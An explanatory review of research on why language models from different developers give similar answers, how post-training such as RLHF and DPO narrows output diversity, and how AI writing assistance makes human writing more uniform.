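Two unconnected models can agree more often than their overall accuracy predicts because some questions are harder than others. If two models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 49 percent of questions and both wrong on 9 percent, so they will match on 58 percent. Now suppose half the questions are easy, with each model right 95 percent of the time, and half are hard, with each right 45 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 70 percent, but even if nothing connects the models, they match on 90.5 percent of the easy questions and 50.5 percent of the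 hard ones, or 70.5 percent overall. An analyst who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra 12.5 points for evidence of a connection between the models.

To account for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory from the study of exams. It models the probability of a correct response as

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which lets the formula allow for tempting wrong options. With this baseline, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and some of the correlations became slightly negative.

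However, the analyst has to estimate question difficulty from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, although these models probably have much in common. This was because the method classified any question the models all missed as hard. The excess appeared when the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

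The HELM models may be too similar to show whether they agree because the questions are difficult or because they share failings. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and some excess agreement remained among them. These models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families, not their strengths in particular subjects.

Adjusting for difficulty can also remove the agreement that worries critics of shared data. If a myth is common on the web and every model repeats it, a question about the myth will look hard, and the baseline will treat the identical wrong answers as expected. This is reasonable for testing whether models differ once the question is taken into account, but less so for finding out whether a user who consults three chatbots will hear the same myth from all of them.

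### Three forecasters

Forecasts seem to offer a cleaner test, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs.

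Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise", but the measure exaggerates their similarity. Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, so errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two people independently pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions that turn out yes half the time, each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier research, not from people answering these questions.

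The models might also agree because they were trained on text that reported the outcomes. When Spiro excluded the 27 percent of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. Spiro concludes that such leakage does not explain the result. The check is imperfect because it also excludes questions that the models forecast well without leaked answers, and it keeps leaked questions on which at least one model was less confident.

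A simpler and more persuasive finding is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping data, similar tuning and similar architecture as possible causes of the models' agreement, but did not test them. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that models rating classroom transcripts agreed more with one another than with expert raters, but did not test why either. Shared web text is a plausible explanation for both results.

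### Are better models converging on one world?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, offers an explanation other than shared data for why models agree. A representation is the list of numbers that a model converts an input into. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learned from pictures and another from text. If so, developers who used entirely different data would still end up with similar models.

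Researchers test this with matched items, such as photographs and their captions. They give one half of each pair to each model, find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, and calculate how many of the neighbours are the same:

score = average over all items of (shared neighbours / k)

If three of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the item scores 0.3. With 1,001 items, unrelated models would score 10/1,000, or 0.01, by chance.

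Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several other measures have a chance level that rises with the size of the models. Representations with more numbers in them look more alike even when they are unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, 900 for two models with 30 layers each, and researchers often report only the best match, which can be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the items, so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and then corrected the scores. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The models still agreed about which items were nearest neighbours, but not about the distances.

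In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour score covers only which items are close, whereas the measures of overall arrangement cover all the items and also depend on numerical distances or similarities. They therefore compared overall arrangement without comparing distances. For each of two models, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted the links the two sets shared. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also tended to grow with the models' capability. The hypothesis therefore looks stronger than Gröger and colleagues concluded, provided it is about which items belong together and not how far apart they are.

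Researchers also dispute what the hypothesis means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess it without first specifying when two representations count as the same, since almost any two would match under a loose enough standard, while models of different sizes generally could not match under a strict one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Models could share a statistical description of their data, but this would not show that only one world lies behind it, so the hypothesis can't decide between Mol's many realities and Davidson's one.

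Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not explain why chatbots give the same answers. Two models could both represent drought, exhausted soil and seed policy as closely related to a failed harvest, yet one might answer "drought" nine times in ten and the other "soil". The answer depends on how each model turns its representation into probabilities for the next word, and tuning changes those probabilities. Many of the models in these tests process images and do not answer questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations might explain the shared errors they found, but they did not test the link.

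The idea that models converge because they represent the same world also poorly explains why they agree on questions without a correct answer. For example, "river" is no more accurate a metaphor for time than "thief". If models prefer one of them, the preference more likely comes from what people have written or how developers tuned the models.

### Changing one component at a time

To find out what causes agreement, researchers have to change one thing and hold the others fixed. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) did this for training data in *Picking on the Same Person*, to test what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same components, such as data or a base model, will more often fail the same people. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if three systems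 each fail 20 percent of people and their failures are independent, all three should fail the same 0.8 percent. If all three instead fail the same 4 percent, the score is 5.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models on credit and census records to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each learned from different records drawn at random from the same source. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the models with shared records were usually wrong about the same people more often. In some cases, the models with separate records had more errors in common.

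This experiment isolates training data as a cause, though in models far simpler than a chatbot. The difference between the two conditions shrank as the datasets grew, because two large samples from one source contain much the same information. Two companies that crawl the web separately to train language models may likewise collect different documents with nearly the same information about what people write online, so avoiding overlap between their documents might do little to make their models differ.

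*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically why shared data can create shared blind spots. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to some group. A random sample of 1,000 people contains nobody from the group with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Every model trained on such a sample may fail the group, and retraining from a new random starting point does not help, because the sample contains no information about the group. Three independent samples would all miss the group only about 5 percent of the time, but new samples help only if the source includes the group.

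Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, models built on CLIP, a large shared model, failed on the same photographs less often than models trained only on the celebrity pictures. The researchers guess that CLIP's broad training data kept the models from picking up quirks of the celebrity collection. If they are right, sharing a large and varied source can make errors less alike than sharing a small one.

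Experiments of this kind are much harder with large language models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, rejected pretraining one model on different collections of text as too expensive, and swapped the tuning data instead. They tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two different sets of instructions, and tested the results for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. They then scored how tightly the tuned models grouped together, with higher scores meaning tighter groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. Sharing a base model therefore made models more alike than sharing tuning data did.

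This points to pretraining, but not specifically to its data, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. The result also counts against a simple version of the shared-data explanation, since both base models learned largely from web text and their biases still differed. Tuning methods probably matter as well. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that, on one measure, repetition after tuning ranged from 1.0 to 28.5 percent across three model families.

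If models from different companies agreed only because of tuning, their base models should not agree. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three base models from different developers to complete metaphors after an opening that imitated a chatbot ("Sure! Happy to help."). The table gives each model's most common image and how often it appeared.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
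|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Some of the agreement clearly exists before tuning. All three models favoured a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, and their images of hope all gave off light. Their images of nostalgia had nothing in common. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the training text, so they can't say where the favoured metaphors come from. Their preliminary analysis suggests that a metaphor's frequency in the text does not by itself predict its dominance.

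The favourites could also come partly from other models. Base models now learn from a lot of machine-written text, and Fortier and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on another model's output inherited its biases. Two developers who trained on text from the same older chatbot could end up with similar models even if they had gathered completely different web pages.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) did vary the pretraining text, comparing models trained on two collections, OpenWebText and The Pile. The models also had three architectures and ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In all of them, the predictions for individual words changed in much the same way during training. Three factors could explain up to 98 percent of the variation in these predictions: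 how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how closely its meaning fits the context.

Those are mostly facts about English, and any two large collections of English will reflect them. The study measured word predictions, not answers to open questions, but its result fits Bommasani and colleagues' experiment, in which separate samples from one source became interchangeable as they grew. Models may agree more because all of their training pages come from the same written culture than because developers copy the same pages. Testing this in chatbots would require training otherwise identical models on text from very different sources, tuning them in the same way, and asking each why the harvest failed. If this explanation is right, a company that wants its model to give different answers will need text from people who are missing from the web.

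## How does post-training narrow a model's range?

Base models already produce some answers more often than others. Post-training can make those answers, or others that developers reward, so common that the rest rarely appear. A base model might attribute a failed harvest to bad weather in 60 percent of its answers and to bad farming in the other 40 percent. After post-training, it might give bad weather as the cause nearly every time, even if it has lost no information about soil. The size of the shift depends on which examples and rewards developers choose and how strongly they train the model towards them.

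### Examples, rewards and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning is the part of post-training that trains a model on example answers. It adjusts the model to reduce the average of −ln p across the examples, where p is the probability that the model gives the example answer. If every example about a failed harvest blames the weather, the average is lowest when the model always blames the weather. If 60 percent of the examples blame the weather and 40 percent blame the farming, the average is lowest when the model blames each in those same proportions. Fine-tuning therefore pushes a model toward the range of its examples, whether that range is wide or narrow.

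Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores for two answers predict that people will split evenly between them. If 55 percent of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during training. For mathematics and code, a checking program can do this instead.

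Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the comparisons to adjust the language model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain that DPO and RLHF aim at the same optimum.

### From a small advantage to a near monopoly

If training maximized reward and nothing else, the answer with the highest score would take over completely. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this "distribution collapse". Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximizes

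average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_base(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. A larger β means a weaker tie to the base model. (Some papers put β in front of the penalty instead, which reverses its meaning.) For a prompt x, the best distribution over answers y is

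π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that answers citing the weather as the cause receive 0.1 more reward than answers citing the farming. At β = 10, the weather answers have a weight of 0.6 × exp(1), or 1.63, and the farming answers keep their weight of 0.4. The weather answers' share is then 1.63 / 2.03, or about 80 percent.

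| β | Blames the weather | Blames the farming |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

When β is 10, the penalty stops the shift at 80 percent. Moving from 60 to 80 percent raises the average reward by 0.020 and adds a penalty of 0.009. Moving to 100 percent would raise the reward by 0.040 but add a penalty of 0.051. When β is 50, the penalty for moving to 100 percent would be only 0.010, so the shift continues to nearly 100 percent.

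A slim majority of raters can therefore lead a model to give the same answer almost every time. If the base model gives two answers equally often and 55 percent of raters prefer the first, the reward gap is 0.2. At β = 1, the tuned model gives the first answer 55 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. At β = 10, it gives that answer 88 percent of the time, and at β = 50, more than 99.9 percent.

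Post-training can also make another answer more common than the one the base model favours. If the farming answers received the extra 0.1 reward instead, the two would be equally common at a β of about 4, and the farming answers would reach 64 percent at β = 10.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with common settings, the optimum of the training objective is often concentrated on one answer. Mode collapse means that a model's output shrinks to one or a few answers. In one of their examples, two answers start out equally likely, one earns 0.1 more reward, and β is 1,000 in the notation used here. At the optimum, the better-rewarded answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. More computing power or better optimization would only bring the model closer to this result.

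The penalty, KL divergence, gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. GX-Chen and colleagues show that either order can produce one peak or several, although many researchers expected one order to favour a single peak and the other to cover all the good answers. The size of β, the gaps in reward and the base model's probabilities matter more than the order.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the base model gives every answer some probability, the penalty keeps all of those probabilities above zero. The two results are compatible, because a probability above zero can still be as small as 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for any user to ever see the answer.

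### When several answers are equally good

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential term is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model for any β. For example, a checking program might give every correct proof a score of 1 and every wrong proof a score of 0. If the base model gives Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes fifteen times as often as Euler's, the ideal tuned model does too, although it gives fewer wrong proofs.

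Real training may do worse than the ideal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that favours common answers even when the rewards are equal. In their simplified model of training, an answer's score changes in proportion to

(its current probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

Post-training reinforces a common answer more than an equally good rare one, which makes the common answer even more common.

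Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers give the weather as the cause, 20 percent give farming, and the other 50 percent are nonsense. Both explanations receive a reward of 1, and nonsense receives 0. By the time the equations bring nonsense down to 1 percent, weather answers make up 82 percent and farming answers 17 percent. The ratio of weather to farming answers rises from 1.5 to 4.8, even though both receive the same reward.

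Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto one answer unavoidable under these conditions. In this example, the collapse would be very slow from here on, because once nearly all answers are good, they all earn close to the average reward and the training updates shrink. A KL penalty would also pull the ratio back toward 1.5. But developers sometimes leave the penalty out, and the loop also appears in practice. On a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, a model trained with GRPO, a standard method, mostly visited one of them.

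### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that real rewards, unlike the arbitrary numbers used so far, favour familiar text because people who compare answers tend to prefer it, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text seems more truthful when it is easy to process. Even a perfect reward model would learn this bias, because it is part of the preferences the model has to predict.

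To formalize the idea, they use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical a text is:

r = r_true + α · ln π_base

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π* ∝ π_base^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r_true)

Training now raises the base model's distribution to a power greater than 1. If the two explanations of the harvest are equally good, the last factor cancels. When αβ is 4, the power is 5. Since 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ is about 0.010, a 60/40 split becomes about 88/12. A temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect if it applied to whole answers instead of individual tokens.

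Typicality bias always favours responses the base model is already more likely to produce, unlike an arbitrary gap in reward. If base models from different developers have the same most likely response, raters with this bias would make it even more likely in all of them.

*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The paper estimates α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

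These estimates make some bias plausible, but they have two limitations. Among equally correct answers, the more typical one may also be clearer or better organized, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. The researchers also measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so one can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much a real model will narrow.

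### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

Formulas describe what training aims at. To see what it does in practice, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes a copy after each stage. All the copies they tested have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, but they followed three routes:

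- The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, written by two other language models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from more sources and had no reasoning steps.
- The RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and DPO. Their developer applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

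Karouzos and colleagues gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, from summaries and algebra to stories and contested questions about values. They collected 16 answers per prompt and measured semantic diversity as the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
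|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of distinct answers, calculated from the similarities between embeddings, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 out of 16. The wording didn't become more repetitive in the same way. On story prompts, the Think model's vocabulary became much more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning.

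The first two routes were linked because the developer built the Instruct model from the Think model after fine-tuning, which had already removed 62 percent of the diversity. Further fine-tuning on more varied sources reduced the loss to 38 percent, so some of the narrowing is reversible. DPO then removed most of what the Instruct model had regained. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on the Think model's diversity because little remained.

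They recommend drawing examples from more than two teacher models. This is reasonable advice, but the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as whether they contain reasoning. The Instruct model, which had more sources, also ended up slightly less varied than the Think model.

RL-Zero appears to keep nearly all the variety, but it also changed the models much less than Think or Instruct training did. On a test of school mathematics, the base model was right 56 percent of the time, the RL-Zero models 50 to 61 percent and the Think model 93 percent. An automatic judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, but preferred the RL-Zero models' stories only about half the time. The result does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, because they describe where reinforcement learning ends up if it runs to completion, and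 these models probably stopped far short of that.

Other studies differ on which stage narrows a model's range the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts a study in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes another in which models were asked to draw an answer at random from a stated distribution. Tuned models tended to give one answer, and this tendency grew at every stage of post-training. The Olmo 3 results suggest that the effect of each stage depends on the data and on the model produced by the previous stage. If so, we should expect studies of different models to find different stages responsible.

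The tuned models in such experiments can often describe the distribution correctly but can't sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this gap to post-training aimed at following instructions. For example, a model could correctly state that historians are split roughly evenly among three causes of a famine, and still name the same cause every time someone asks for one.

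Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the answer narrows the Think model. When they blocked the reasoning, accuracy fell, by up to 32 percent on the hardest tasks, while diversity mostly stayed low. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and not in the answer format. But blocking the reasoning made the model's summaries of forum posts twice as varied, and its summaries of news articles more than twice as varied. The news summaries also became much worse, so some of their added variety probably came from bad summarizing.

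### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Losing variety can be an improvement. If a model gives eight different wrong answers to an equation and then learns to solve it, its answers become more alike. The Olmo 3 study uses six tasks with checkable answers to separate this kind of loss from the loss of good alternatives.

The researchers measure diversity twice, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. If tuning reduced the first figure from 0.20 to 0.10 and the second from 0.12 to 0.09, diversity would fall by 0.10 among all answers but by only 0.03 among the correct ones. About 30 percent of the loss would then be real narrowing, and the rest would come from removing mistakes.

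| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short programs, first test | 38% |
| Short programs, second test | under 10% |

People who say that post-training destroys variety and people who say that it removes errors can therefore both be right, depending on the task.

Variety among correct answers is also useful for improving accuracy. A common method is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. On school mathematics, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4, but the Think model had little room to improve. The Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model had similar room to improve on a set of algebra problems, where both solved about 49 percent. The RL-Zero model's correct answers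 were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Voting lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When a model's most common answer is a myth, asking the same question sixteen times makes the myth look better supported.

The study can't split the loss this way for questions without an answer key, where some of the largest losses occurred. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think and Instruct models both lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity. It is unclear how much of this was a loss of perspectives, because base models often wander off the subject, and an irrelevant answer raises the average distance between answers as much as a new point of view does. A second measure, which checks whether answers contradict one another, fell only slightly for the Think model on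 these prompts. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether the remaining contradictions reflect different positions or incoherence.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

A narrow default need not be a problem if users can easily change it, for example by asking for the farmers' view of a failed harvest. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training also affects how well a model responds to such requests. They measured a model's default, meaning the side it takes when the prompt names none, and its steerability, meaning its ability to adopt a perspective faithfully when told to.

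They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers each. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The answers represent opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward one end and another copy toward the opposite end. They then tested both copies on new questions in three ways:

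1. They asked the question without naming a perspective.
2. They described one end of the dimension and told the model to answer accordingly, then did the same for the other end. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.
3. They described each end and asked which answer expressed it. A question counted as recognized only if the model was right both times.

The table shows averages over twelve fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1. The last column comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained the finished copies on only the third kind of question.

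| Share of questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Both instructions followed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both sides recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided training first changed the model's default position and then made it almost impossible to steer the model to the other side. The effect extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. RLHF and DPO led to similar losses of steerability. With DPO, steerability was above 80 percent at β = 0.5 but below 25 percent at β = 20.

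Disagreement among raters did little to stop the models from favouring the majority view. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the reward models still learned to favour the majority side on almost every question. At the highest β, the models trained with RLHF chose that side by default 93 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when the labels were unanimous. With a split of 55 to 45, the figure was 70 percent. These RLHF figures are less certain than the others because many of those models put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters the researchers scored.

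Dierking and colleagues conclude that when models failed to follow the untrained side, they usually also failed to recognize it. But the low recognition score may reflect a habit more than a loss of understanding. A model that always picks the option it was trained to pick always gets one of the two sides wrong, so it scores zero on recognition however well it understands the question. Random guessing would score 25 percent, while the trained models scored 11 percent. A small amount of recognition training also restored the ability quickly. However, that training was worded like the steering instructions, so steerability may have recovered partly through practice on similar prompts.

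The models were also much easier to steer when they answered in their own words. The researchers removed the answer options and asked for the untrained side, and an automatic judge scored the replies on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so most replies presumably still leaned toward the requested side, though less clearly. Someone who types an ordinary question would therefore see a smaller loss than the table suggests.

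A second experiment used survey questions on which American groups disagree. Before training, Llama 3.1 gave the position of very liberal Democrats on 82 percent of the political questions. Training toward one group reduced steerability on these questions from 46 to 31 percent. Recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, so the loss of recognition on CDEval may depend on the kind of question.

The setup is artificial, as the researchers say. Developers of real assistants train for many goals at once and do not usually train a model on only one side of a single disagreement. The experiments show that one-sided training can weaken steerability, but not how much this has happened to the chatbots people use. A loss of steerability during post-training could explain the stereotyped answers that Haghighi and colleagues received when they asked chatbots for non-Western ontologies, though thin coverage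 of those ontologies in the training text would have the same effect.

### Fine-tuning can also leave models too varied

Narrowing is not the only possible error. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with that of the people it is supposed to imitate:

R = P(two model answers match) / P(two people's answers match)

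If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, two random people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If a model splits 88 to 12, two of its answers match with probability 0.79. R, the ratio of the model's agreement rate to people's, is then about 1.5, so the model is too uniform. A model that splits 50 to 50 has an R of 0.96 and is slightly too varied.

A mathematical analysis shows that fine-tuning on a limited number of examples can leave a model either too varied or too uniform compared with people. A model that has seen few examples still resembles its starting point, so if it started out more varied than people, it may remain so. Small networks trained on an invented language were too varied at the smallest sample sizes and became too uniform with somewhat more data.

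They then tested four small Gemma and Qwen models that their developers had already post-trained. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with typical values of R between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the two Gemma models were too uniform, but both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did.

Further fine-tuning on people's actual answers moved the models toward R = 1, the human level, whether they started above or below it. A small amount of fine-tuning could move a model further from 1. One Qwen model's R started near 1 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and rose to 2.2 before falling back toward 1. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys.

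Skobelev and colleagues give good evidence that a language model can reproduce human variety when its training examples contain it. But R measures only how spread out the answers are. If people split 60 to 40 and a model splits 40 to 60, R is exactly 1, even though the model favors the minority answer. The method also needs many people's answers to the same questions. Surveys supply these, but a typical fine-tuning dataset contains answers selected for quality, often only one per prompt.

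## Does using models narrow what people think and imagine?

If a chatbot's answers nearly always give the weather as the cause of a failed harvest, its users might stop thinking of other causes, or they might still think of them on their own. Researchers have run many experiments on what people write with a model's help, and a few on the opinions they hold afterwards. There is much less evidence about what users take to be real or possible.

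### Wording

People might preserve their own way of putting things by editing what a model writes for them. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,501 British adults. Each person rated their position on three political proposals and wrote a paragraph explaining each position. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. Then 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes, without knowing which versions came from a model.

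The writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases. Readers' ratings varied less for the AI versions on 22 of the 29 attributes. For how confident the writer seemed, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points on a 100-point scale. The models made hesitant writers seem much more confident but barely changed the impression given by writers who already seemed confident. All three models pushed most ratings in the same direction, so switching models would have made little difference.

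The study measured how writers come across, which can become more uniform without their opinions changing. But models also change what a text claims. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave three models the same drafts and feedback. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, even when the instruction was only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model asked only to correct the grammar removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

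The comparison shows how models change a text, but it doesn't show which changes people would accept, because no student had a chance to reject these edits. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that people would accept most of them.

Similar changes appear in published writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of researchers' native languages are fading from their English abstracts. The traces faded further when a model rewrote the abstracts, but this result is an upper bound on the effect, because researchers do not run every abstract through one model. Uniform wording is also weak evidence of uniform ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same.

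### Ideas

Most of this research builds on an experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned 293 people to three groups and asked each person to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked without help, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories for novelty and usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were.

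| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (100-point scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The change in similarity equals 9 to 11 percent of the range of scores among people who worked alone, which was only 8.1 points. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most from the ideas, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

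Similarity here is again cosine similarity between embeddings, and some embedding models give longer texts higher scores regardless of their content. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the 293 stories again with three other embedding models. The effect of a single AI idea, originally 0.56 standard deviations, was 0.29 to 0.50 with these models. The AI-assisted stories were also 10 to 17 percent longer. When Liu and Shu controlled for length with one length-sensitive embedding model, the effect fell to 0.21 and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The effect is probably real but smaller than first reported.

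*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared people who wrote argumentative essays with GPT-3 (a base model), with InstructGPT (a version tuned on human feedback), or with no help. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's range. Most of the uniformity came from InstructGPT's contributions, and the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the study gives no sign that the writers' own ideas narrowed.

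Sourati and colleagues review two other experiments that found more uniform content. In one, by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people who worked without it. But their ideas were less diverse, and they felt less responsible for them. In the other, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had Indians and Americans write about cultural topics such as food. With a model's help, the Indians' essays became more like the Americans' and lost details such as rituals and collective symbols. This convergence is more serious than similarity between two short stories, because the lost details belonged mostly to one group.

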